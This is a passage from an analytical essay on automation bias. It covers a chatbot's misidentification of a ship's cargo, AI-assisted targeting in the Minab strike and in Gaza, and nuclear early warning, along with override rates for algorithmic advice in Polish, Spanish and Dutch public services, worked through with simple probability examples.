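2. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and its answer wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components.
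3. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to put the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command.
4. Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to board the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air.
5. Before anyone boarded, officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had produced its contents and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation.

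CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* adds that CNN could not find out which AI tool the analyst had used or what the ship was carrying. One source claimed the incident "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have responded if the US had boarded the ship.

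In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the analyst's mistake a textbook example of automation bias. It probably was, if a trained analyst could have found evidence against the chatbot's answer in the manifest or the intercepted signals. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming expert at Stanford University and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their data long before AI. In her view, AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

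The commanders made a different mistake. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work in the usual format, which is not automation bias if they did not know a machine was involved. If American commanders, like the participants in Shereshevsky's study, are more willing to act on information from a human officer than from software, presenting the chatbot's finding as an analyst's report made them more likely to act on it. Commanders' scepticism of AI cannot protect them unless reports disclose where AI contributed.

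Successive checks provide much more protection than one, but only if each person examines the evidence independently. Suppose an analyst misses 50% of a chatbot's errors, a reviewing officer misses 40% of the errors the analyst passes on, and a commander misses 50% of those that reach him or her. Then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, of the errors lead to action. If the officer and the commander read only the analyst's summary, they have little chance of finding the errors, and close to 50% could lead to action.

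In the ship case, the check that caught the error traced the claim back to its origin. Keating points out that CNN did not report exactly how the officials discovered the error, so it is unclear whether a routine procedure or luck stopped the operation. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the US armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in selecting targets.

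### Counting accepted errors

The number of errors that get past the people checking them depends on three factors:

accepted errors = recommendations × share wrong × share of wrong ones accepted

Unlike the commission-error rate, the last factor includes mistakes that the person would have made without the software, which are just as harmful to the people in a wrongly targeted building.

An invented example shows how the factors interact in a headquarters that uses software to propose targets:

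| Situation | Recommendations | Share wrong | Share of wrong ones accepted | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 3% | 40% | 12 |
| Staff check more carefully | 1,000 | 3% | 20% | 6 |
| The data improve | 1,000 | 1% | 40% | 4 |
| The data improve and staff check less | 1,000 | 1% | 60% | 6 |
| The same, with five times as many targets | 5,000 | 1% | 60% | 30 |

In the last row, each recommendation is a third as likely to be wrong as at the start, yet the headquarters accepts two and a half times as many errors. Commanders who buy faster software usually want to use the speed, so the number of recommendations may rise just as the staff begin to relax.

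The formula also shows that a difference between countries matters more when more of the recommendations are wrong. If one country's staff accept 5 percentage points more of the wrong recommendations than another's, they will accept, on average, half an additional error per 1,000 recommendations when 1% are wrong and five when 10% are wrong. A government with poor data therefore has more to gain from careful staff, but it might gain even more by correcting the data.

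The formula leaves out some harm. An article in War on the Rocks warns of a "triage trap", in which AI determines which options a commander sees. If the AI doesn't show the commander a warning, the commander can't use it to reject a recommendation.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American air strikes hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 175.

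The best-supported explanation is that the US military had outdated data. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes satellite images that showed walls, separate entrances and a playground years before the attack. An intelligence analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

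Other reports are consistent with this account. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account of the same two failures, a missed note and systems that did not exchange information. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. These failures did not require AI, since a planner with a paper copy of the database would have had the same wrong entry.

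The role of AI is less certain. During the campaign, Central Command used the Maven Smart System to help generate and prioritise targets. This software from Palantir combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* relays claims from Bloomberg's sources that Central Command relied too much on such systems. The sources also say that a decision to launch a large-scale strike left less time to finalise the targets, and that resources for protecting civilians were reduced. Palantir denies responsibility for the original data and says there is no evidence that its software caused the error.

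In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the strike. This does not rule out automation bias, which is a human error. Planners who failed to check a recommendation would be at fault even if the software had processed its data perfectly.

To establish over-reliance, investigators would have to show that someone accepted Maven's output when a check was possible and would probably have exposed the error. The satellite images suggest that such a check existed. But the published accounts do not identify anyone who looked at a recent image and approved the target anyway, or who had time to look and chose not to. If the planners had no time to look, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace, as it would under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition.

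American forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which War on the Rocks describes as roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure is the average interval between strikes, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. If 50 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each team could have spent 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have prepared some targets before the war. The figure does show how much work the campaign required, but investigators would need staffing records and logs to tell how carefully people did it.

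Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot, Arab News reports. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). At Minab, approval could have prevented the strike only if the person giving it had known about the school.

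The official findings remain unpublished. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a broadcast from early October, states that a preliminary internal Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible. In mid-October, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the full report until at least after the November elections. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said publicly that it was still under way. The claim that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack therefore comes from anonymous accounts of the investigation, and nobody outside the government can yet check it.

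The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has nevertheless tightened its targeting process and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, mentions dozens of adjustments to Maven, new public data on where civilians are, and AI checks on what a building is used for. Palantir also built tools to look for gaps and contradictions in the underlying intelligence. Some defence officials and experts still consider the chance of a similar strike high.

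These AI checks address the right problem, but staff may come to assume that any target the new tool doesn't flag is safe to strike. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong and that staff catch 60% of them without the tool, so 8 remain. With the tool, staff remove every target it flags, but because they rely on it, they catch only 20% of the wrong targets it misses. If the tool flags 15 of the 20 wrong targets, 4 remain. If it flags only 5, 12 remain, which is more than before. In this example, the tool has to flag more than half of the wrong targets to reduce the number of missed errors. It is more likely to do so if it uses recent images than if it rechecks the same database.

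There is little evidence that earlier versions of Maven made strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early American experiments with military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the AI reduced harm. Civilian harm increased when the military introduced the system. That does not prove the AI caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes can change at the same time.

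### Lavender in Gaza

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system, is about how carefully people checked its output. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that early in the Gaza war, military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for targets that Lavender identified as Hamas members. According to Keating's summary, they did so despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

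The Israeli army rejected this description in April 2024. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts could both be partly true, because soldiers under pressure may not follow a written rule.

At an error rate of 10%, 10 of every 100 names would be wrong. Nearly all 10 would get through if personnel approved almost every name, but only 2 would if independent examinations caught 80% of the errors. To find out which happened, investigators would need a log of how many names the analysts rejected and a fresh review of a random sample of those they approved.

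Arab News later wrote that Israeli analysts had reportedly identified some 50 targets a year before they used Lavender and several other systems, and up to 100 a day with them. If they kept up the highest rate for a year, they would produce 730 times as many. Accepted errors would increase by the same factor unless the targets became more accurate or people checked them better. An army can therefore kill many more people by mistake even if no analyst becomes less careful.

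Some accepted errors in Gaza may have resulted from policy rather than automation bias. If commanders knew the error rate and considered it tolerable, an analyst might have carried out their policy without overestimating the software's accuracy.

+972's account seems to conflict with the experiments by Shereshevsky and his colleagues, which found algorithm aversion among Israeli military personnel. If both findings are correct, members of the same armed forces were reluctant to follow software in one setting and approved its output almost automatically in another. Nationality can't explain that difference, but workload and orders could. A soldier in an experiment can take time over a hypothetical strike, while an analyst in a war may have to approve a certain number of targets by the evening.

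### Petrov's false alarm

The best-known case of a person rejecting a false warning also provides little evidence about automation bias in his country. On 26 September 1983, Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches, reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

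Petrov's scepticism was based on knowledge from outside the system about what a real attack would probably look like, not just on a general distrust of computers. General distrust would also have been dangerous, since an officer who dismisses every alarm will dismiss a real one. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner they had reported as descending, although Aegis data correctly showed it climbing.

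Thirty years later, Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he said. He evidently did not think that every Soviet officer would have done the same. Even if 19 out of 20 would have reported an attack, there was still a 1 in 20 chance that the officer on duty would act as Petrov did.

Soviet nuclear planners were also willing to automate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter, a Cold War system. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and received no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send them the order to strike. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. A historian could cite Perimeter as evidence that the Soviet military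 trusted machines, even though the Petrov case could support the opposite conclusion.

### False alarms on two sides

When two rivals each watch for an attack, a mistake by either can start a war. Let q be the probability that a side receives a serious false alarm in a given year, and let a and b be the shares of false alarms that side A and side B would accept and act on. The probability that A acts on a false alarm is qa, so the probability that it doesn't is 1 − qa. If the two sides' alarms and decisions are independent, the probability that neither acts is (1 − qa)(1 − qb). Therefore:

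chance that at least one side acts = 1 − (1 − qa)(1 − qb)

The following invented figures assume that each side has a 5% chance of a false alarm each year:

| Share A accepts | Share B accepts | Chance that at least one acts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 0% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 2% | 0.2% |

In the first row, B accounts for almost all the joint risk. If A became perfectly careful, the joint risk would fall only from 1.1% to 1.0%, because it can never be lower than B's own risk, qb. If B halved its acceptance rate, the joint risk would fall by nearly half. Over 20 years, the rates in the first row would give about a 20% chance that at least one side acted on a false alarm, compared with 4% if both sides were as careful as A.

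Cutting either side's rate of accepting false warnings by one percentage point lowers the joint risk by about the same amount. The less careful side can reduce the risk more because it has more room to improve. The more careful side therefore has a selfish reason to help its rival verify warnings, although it may hesitate to reveal how its own sensors work.

If the two sides' systems are not equally reliable, each needs its own value of q. Suppose A has a 10% chance of a false alarm each year and accepts 10% of them, while B has a 2% chance and accepts 30%. A's annual risk is then 1% and B's is 0.6%, even though A's officers are much more careful. Ranking the two countries by automation bias would wrongly identify B as the greater danger.

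The assumption of independence can also fail. The same event, such as unusual sunlight or a deception by a third party, could trigger both sides' alarms. With the figures in the table's first row, the chance that at least one side acted would then barely change, from 1.10% to 1.08%, but the chance that both acted would rise 20-fold, from 0.001% to 0.02%. If both acted, neither would have a calm opponent able to explain the mistake.

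One side's reaction can also raise the other's risk. If A believes an alarm and puts its bombers on alert, B's sensors will detect real and worrying activity, and B's officers will have more reason to believe their next alarm. The formula omits this feedback, so it may understate the danger in a crisis.

Acting on a false alarm can mean anything from boarding a ship to launching missiles, and the other side may choose not to retaliate. In the ship case, China could have chosen how to respond to the boarding, but it could not have prevented the American analyst's error, however careful its own analysts were.

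### Allies who share a system

Errors can spread between allies that share software or data. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025, according to Arab News. Allies that use the same product don't necessarily share data, but much of the benefit of a common system comes from pooling what they know.

Suppose that two allies keep separate records of possible targets, that 3% of the entries in each are wrong, and that the mistakes are unrelated. Both records will be wrong about the same site in only 0.09% of cases (0.03 × 0.03), so comparing them exposes nearly every error. If the allies share one record, both will be wrong about 3% of the sites. Each may still take the other's agreement as confirmation, although both are relying on the same mistaken entry.

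The harm from a shared error depends on who has to approve a strike. Suppose two allies independently review the same wrong recommendation, and one accepts 10% of such recommendations while the other accepts 40%. If either can strike alone, there is a 46% chance that at least one will act on it (1 − 0.9 × 0.6). If both have to approve, the chance is 4% (0.1 × 0.4). This protection weakens if the second ally starts to approve whatever the first has approved, because the chance then rises to 10% or 40%, depending on which decides first.

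The careful ally may also suffer for the other's mistake. War on the Rocks warns that even a lawful strike can divide a coalition, and a strike on a school could do so more easily. Voters are unlikely to care which member of the alliance approved the target if their own government supplied the data.

Sharing also means that one country's correction can protect all the others. If an allied analyst notices a playground on an old military site and updates the shared record, nobody else has to notice it. But someone has to make sure corrections reach the record. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 note did not reach it even within one country's intelligence system.

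### Nuclear forces that can survive an attack

False alarms are most dangerous when a government believes it must launch its nuclear weapons quickly or lose them. Horowitz therefore argues that the effect of AI on nuclear risk will ultimately depend on how well states can retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as their second-strike capability. He considers automation bias a real danger but expects it to decline as people gain experience with AI.

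Horowitz starts with the choices governments make before any alarm. A state confident that its submarines or mobile missiles would survive an attack can wait to verify a warning, so it has little to gain from fast but unreliable AI. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes may be more willing to automate its early warning, give local commanders authority to launch in advance, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be more tempted to do so than the United States. He also mentions Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone whose state of development is disputed.

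Whether a country can wait to verify an alarm could matter more than how prone its officers are to automation bias. Suppose that officers in two countries accept 20% of false alarms as real. One country has vulnerable missiles and launches as soon as an officer confirms an alarm, so it acts on 20% of false alarms. The other has secure submarines and waits for a second, independent sensor, which wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, so it acts on only 1% (0.20 × 0.05).

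Automation bias still matters in Horowitz's account, and he describes three stages in how people come to trust a new technology:

- In the automation bias period, people believe that the technology is better than it is. Nuclear risk is highest here, because a military might trust an algorithm with early warning before it is ready.
- In the trust gap period, often after accidents, people believe that the technology is worse than it is. Horowitz compares this to Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better rifles. A military in this position might reject software that could have exposed a false warning.
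- In the calibrated period, experience has brought beliefs into line with performance.

Horowitz adds that a small trust gap could help guard against automation bias in detecting missile attacks. He presents the stages as a conceptual model, not as measurements of any country. Experience also has to be relevant. The US military has used AI programmes since at least 2017, but in early 2026 it used them on a new scale, and its planners' experience of slower operations may not have prepared them for that.

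An early-warning algorithm would be especially hard to calibrate. Developers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks because there have been hardly any real ones, and adversaries might try to deceive it. Officers who had never seen it used during a real attack would not know how far to trust it. If the system had an excellent record in exercises, a future officer in Petrov's position might assume that it was right.

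Horowitz also gives reasons for optimism. Militaries want their weapons to work and to remain under their control, so they have strong incentives not to hand a launch decision to unreliable software. A good algorithm might recognise a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. Time pressure appears to make people worse at working out answers for themselves, so a few extra minutes might reduce mistakes even if they trusted the software as much as before.

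AI may itself reduce confidence in second-strike forces, which is a difficulty for Horowitz's main argument. If drones and algorithms could follow mobile missile launchers, or sensors could track submarines, a country that now feels secure might begin to automate. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon. An attacker would have to locate all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and tracking submarines would require large numbers of quiet, long-lasting sensors. If he is wrong about the pace of technology, second-strike confidence would depend partly on how AI develops and would not be a stable source of safety.

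According to normal accident theory, complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. If this is true of nuclear forces, adding AI to them could endanger even a country with secure submarines. Horowitz accepts that people who credit mainly luck for the absence of accidental nuclear war have reason to consider adding AI inherently risky.

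The type of government may also matter, regardless of how secure its weapons are. An autocrat who fears that officers might disobey an order could prefer a machine, even if his arsenal would survive any attack. He might also reject automation to keep every decision in his own hands. Horowitz thinks that distrust of soldiers could push autocracies towards riskier uses of AI. This claim concerns what leaders choose to install, and does not imply that officers in autocracies accept more wrong warnings.

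Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test these claims. Testing will be difficult because only nine countries have nuclear weapons and they keep most details of their warning systems secret. His argument is also stronger for decisions about nuclear forces than for the events that might lead to a nuclear crisis. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, but American commanders still prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Secure submarines would not have helped the analyst read the manifest, though they might have given both governments time to calm the crisis afterwards.

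## How officials in different countries treat algorithmic advice

Civil servants also act on advice from software when they decide who gets job training, parole or police protection. They usually have more time than a targeting team, and the people affected can often appeal. The best-known experiments on this come from the Netherlands. Records from offices in Poland and Spain show how often staff changed the software's recommendations, but these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the software was wrong.

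### Dutch experiments on judging teachers

In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments in which Dutch participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

| Study | Participants | Did people follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did people follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
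|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 adults | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 adults | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority that people often stereotype negatively. The researchers call this selective adherence, or following advice when it fits a stereotype. The effect was about as strong when the advice came from a human as when it came from an algorithm.

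Selective adherence can lead to unfair results even when the software is fair. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 teachers from the majority and 100 from a minority. If officials reject 70 of the errors about the majority but only 50 of those about the minority, 30 majority teachers and 50 minority teachers suffer from the algorithm's mistakes. The overall commission-error rate is 40%, which does not show the difference between the groups.

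Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people did not defer to the algorithm more than to an expert. They conclude that they found no automation bias, but this comparison cannot rule it out, because people can trust both too much.

The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants may also have been more careful all along, or more eager to give answers that looked fair. Without a similar test from before the scandal, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

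Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe a similar pattern in an experiment by Green and Chen on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Participants agreed with the algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Selective adherence therefore also occurs outside the Netherlands, but the groups that people stereotype differ between countries, so researchers comparing countries would have to choose a relevant group in each.

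### Police officers and escape routes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested Dutch police officers on a task close to their own work. About 400 officers were invited in May 2021, and 124 completed at least one of three scenarios: a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. In each scenario, a map showed two places where officers could try to intercept the suspects. A mock AI, based on a system the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two places.

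The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place they would favour. For example, people who rob cash machines usually flee along a motorway in a fast car, so officers would want to block the motorway. The AI recommended either the place officers would expect or the other one, and sometimes gave a short reason. Officers then chose a place and rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7:

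| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that fitted officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice that went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice about 0.4 points more when it fitted their judgement. Selten and colleagues infer that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what one already believes, and less prone to automation bias.

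The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Officers' average trust score was well above the middle of the scale even when the advice went against their judgement. They also didn't see the two kinds of advice as very different. When asked how well the recommendation fitted their own judgement, they rated the two kinds only about one point apart on average on a seven-point scale.

Selten and colleagues also found that officers were more likely to follow a recommendation if they trusted it more. Each additional point of trust multiplied the odds of following it by about 1.3, so a difference of 0.4 points would raise the odds by only about a tenth, for example from a 60% chance of following the advice to 62%. The difference in trust would explain very little of officers' tendency to follow advice that fitted their judgement, though they may have had other reasons to follow it.

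The experiment originally included a group that received no recommendation. The researchers left it out of the analysis because they did not need it to test their hypotheses, but it would have helped measure how much officers relied on the AI. For example, if 80% of officers chose the motorway without advice and 60% still did so when the AI recommended the other place, the AI would have changed about 20% of the decisions. The scenarios also had no right answer, so an officer who followed unexpected advice did not necessarily make an error, since the advice might have reflected information about escape routes that the officer lacked.

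Explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust, but the data are compatible with an increase of up to 0.4 points, about as much as the effect of advice that fitted the officers' judgement. Another experiment better supports the conclusion that explanations do not help. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared retired police officers with lay users of a predictive policing system. Explanations that combined text and images increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. No type of explanation helped either group to trust the system appropriately.

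Selten and colleagues see both a benefit and a danger in officers' preference for their own judgement. Officers can correct software when its advice clashes with their experience, but they are unlikely to correct an error that matches their prejudices. They may also reject good advice that would have corrected a prejudice. The researchers add that automation bias occurs mainly where people have long used very reliable systems, whereas the mock AI was new to the officers.

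### Wrong advice before a verdict

In many public systems, officials see the software's assessment before forming their own, and Agudo and colleagues tested this arrangement. They recruited 150 people in Spain through an online platform and gave each of them three criminal cases, one for homicide, one for threats and one for trespass. Each case came with seven witness statements. All seven pointed the same way, to either guilt or innocence, five of them clearly and two more ambiguously.

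Participants also received an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, that contradicted the evidence. About half saw it before judging the defendant, and the others judged first. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong advice made people less accurate, especially when it came before their own judgement. Agudo and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust too little from it.

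A fair test of automation bias requires that participants be able to tell when the AI is wrong, and anyone who read the statements could. But the participants were members of the public, and they did not have to sign a decision that could send someone to prison. The researchers cite earlier work in which lay people and professionals behaved alike, but in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's research, civil servants behaved differently from the other participants.

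The experiment imitated RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. In the version that Agudo and colleagues describe, officials see the software's assessment with buttons to confirm or change it, and never have to record a judgement of their own.

### How often officials change a recommendation

Override rates are available for three European systems. Poland's job centres used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories, each with its own kinds of help. AlgorithmWatch, a research group that monitors automated decisions, cites early statistics in *Poland* on how often clerks rejected the software's result. Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported partner violence will suffer it again. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which carries findings by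 The New York Times, cites Spanish officials for the rate at which police accept VioGén's scores. For the third system, RisCanvi, Agudo and colleagues cite an override rate from a 2021 report by Saura and Aragó.

| Country and system | What officials decide | Recommendations changed | Source | What is known of its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, profiling of the unemployed | Which category of help a person can apply for | Just under 1% | Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch | Hard to assess, because access to the algorithm was restricted |
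| Spain (Catalonia), RisCanvi | An inmate's risk of reoffending | 3.2% | Saura and Aragó, cited by Agudo and colleagues | 18% of inmates rated high-risk reoffended |
| Spain, VioGén | A woman's risk of further violence | About 5% | Officials cited by The Star | 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% at low risk reported further harm |

The three systems advised on different matters and their users had different training, so these rates don't show that Polish officials are more prone to automation bias than Spanish ones. The rates also differ between the two systems in Spain.

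The table has no data on officials in Asia, Latin America or Africa, although Agudo and colleagues include China and Argentina among the countries whose courts use algorithmic advice. Rates from Warsaw or Barcelona are a poor guide to what a court official in Buenos Aires would do.

### Polish clerks who did not believe in the system

The Polish software gave each person a score based on 24 pieces of information. Eight of these, such as age, gender and time out of work, came from registration. The rest came from an interview in which the clerk had to match each answer to a list of options. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options.

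The score determined the category. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, 2% of unemployed people were in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the second could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the third had serious difficulties, such as an addiction or a chronic illness, and in practice job centres offered them little. Even if clerks had used every override to move someone out of the third category, they would have helped at most about 3% of the people in it.

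Excessive trust probably does not explain this low rate. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres described profiling as useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Clerks could therefore accept recommendations they thought were wrong.

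Whether this counts as automation bias depends on what the term is meant to explain. The clerks may have relied on the software more than its accuracy warranted. But teaching them that computers make mistakes would have achieved little, because many already thought poorly of this software. More time and protection from blame would have helped more. The clerks were partly protecting themselves, like the Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred to use risk software.

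The log may also leave out some disagreements. A clerk who wanted a different result could choose another of the 22 obstacles and let the software calculate a new score, and the log would then record that the clerk had accepted the software's recommendation. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to match what the unemployed person expected, and that some people learned to game the questions after campaigners won the release of the scoring rules.

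In many areas the computer effectively made the decision, while in others clerks treated its result as one part of a wider assessment. The national rate of just under 1% combines both kinds of office, so it does not describe a typical Polish official.

The number of wrong profiles is also uncertain. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, a study of the Polish algorithm by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, warns that restricted access often prevents outsiders from checking whether such models use reliable data and sound statistics. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third category.

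*Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that the software also changed policy. The law had previously given defined groups access to services, whereas the new system assessed individuals by rules that unknown experts had written and the government kept secret. On this view, ministers had made the important choice before any clerk saw a score. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the system could use, and the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

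### Spanish police and the risk of violence

A woman can be killed if police accept a VioGén score that understates her risk, because the score affects the protection they give her. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

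It is troubling that 56% of the victims had negligible or low ratings, but judging how well VioGén distinguishes dangerous cases also requires knowing what share of all the women assessed had those ratings. If 56% had them, VioGén would be no better than chance at predicting who would be killed. If 85% had them, the other 15% of women would account for 44% of the killings, and a woman with a higher rating would be more than four times as likely to be killed as one with a negligible or low rating. The software would then be useful even though most victims had low ratings.

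Police protection complicates the comparison further. Women with higher scores receive more of it, and it may prevent attacks that the software correctly predicted, so a high score followed by no violence may still have been correct. Among women with low scores, 14% suffered further violence. This figure is easier to interpret because these women received less protection, but it leaves out those who did not report further violence.

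Spanish police learn to overrule VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of gender violence, when the evidence justifies it, yet they accept about 95% of its scores. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, gives the same figure and concludes that the algorithm in effect makes the decision. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few police officers have training in gender-based violence and that some of those without it rely on the software blindly.

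The acceptance rate may also be high because officers supply the information behind the score. They use the woman's answers to complete the questionnaire from which VioGén calculates it, so the score already reflects what the officer learned and chose to record. If an officer and the software use the same information, they should often agree, even if the officer thinks carefully. An officer who misunderstands an answer will also have little reason to doubt the resulting score.

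If a second officer assessed a sample of cases without seeing the score and agreed with VioGén 95% of the time, the acceptance rate would be unremarkable. If the second officer agreed only 70% of the time, the officers who saw the score would probably be deferring to it in many of the remaining 30% of cases.

Outsiders have struggled to check VioGén. Eticas offered the Spanish authorities a free, confidential internal audit. When nothing came of the offer, it began an external audit in 2021 with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence (Eticas, 2024). The Interior Ministry dismissed the result as lacking academic rigour because it relied on 31 interviews when VioGén had produced more than five million assessments, according to an elDiario.es report in the AI Incident Database.

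The ministry's objection is fair for some of the findings. Eticas reports that 80% of the women interviewed had problems with VioGén. If that figure comes from 31 interviews, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points even with a random sample, and the sample was probably not random because a support group helped to find the women. But the objection does not affect the 95% acceptance rate, which Spanish officials have reported themselves. The ministry also turned down the internal audit that could have provided better data.

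### High-risk prisoners who do not reoffend

Officials disagreed with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the inmates it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues note that the interface does not display the 18% figure, so officials probably don't know it.

A high-risk rating can be correct even if the inmate does not reoffend, just as a forecast of an 18% chance of rain can be correct on a dry day. In a hypothetical example, RisCanvi rates 200 of 1,000 inmates as high-risk, and 36 of them (18%) reoffend. Of the other 800, 54 (about 7%) reoffend. The rating is informative because the high-risk group reoffends at nearly three times the rate of the rest. An official who changed every high rating to low would be right about 164 of the 200 inmates, but could no longer tell which group needed more supervision.

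The greater danger is that officials misunderstand the "high risk" label. If they take it to mean that an inmate will probably reoffend, they may refuse parole to someone with an 82% chance of not reoffending. That would be automation bias in how they use the recommendation, but it would not appear in the override rate because they agreed with the rating. Showing the percentage beside the label might reduce this error more than encouraging officials to disagree.

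Euronews (2024) compares two audits of RisCanvi that reached different conclusions. The first, by Eticas, used data from 2015. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who helped develop RisCanvi, replies that a 2016 revision began to distinguish between kinds of violence and reduced false classifications. The other audit was by the Spanish data firm Dribia, which had access to Catalan justice ministry data from 2015 to 2020. It found no serious discrimination by age, gender or nationality, but it also found that the algorithm failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend.

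If RisCanvi rates a young inmate's risk too low, an experienced prison officer might recognise the danger and raise the rating. Human review makes sense for errors that follow a pattern like this. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) examined five risks, including self-harm, violence in prison and violent reoffending. A single override rate for RisCanvi can't show whether officials caught errors better for one of these risks than for another.

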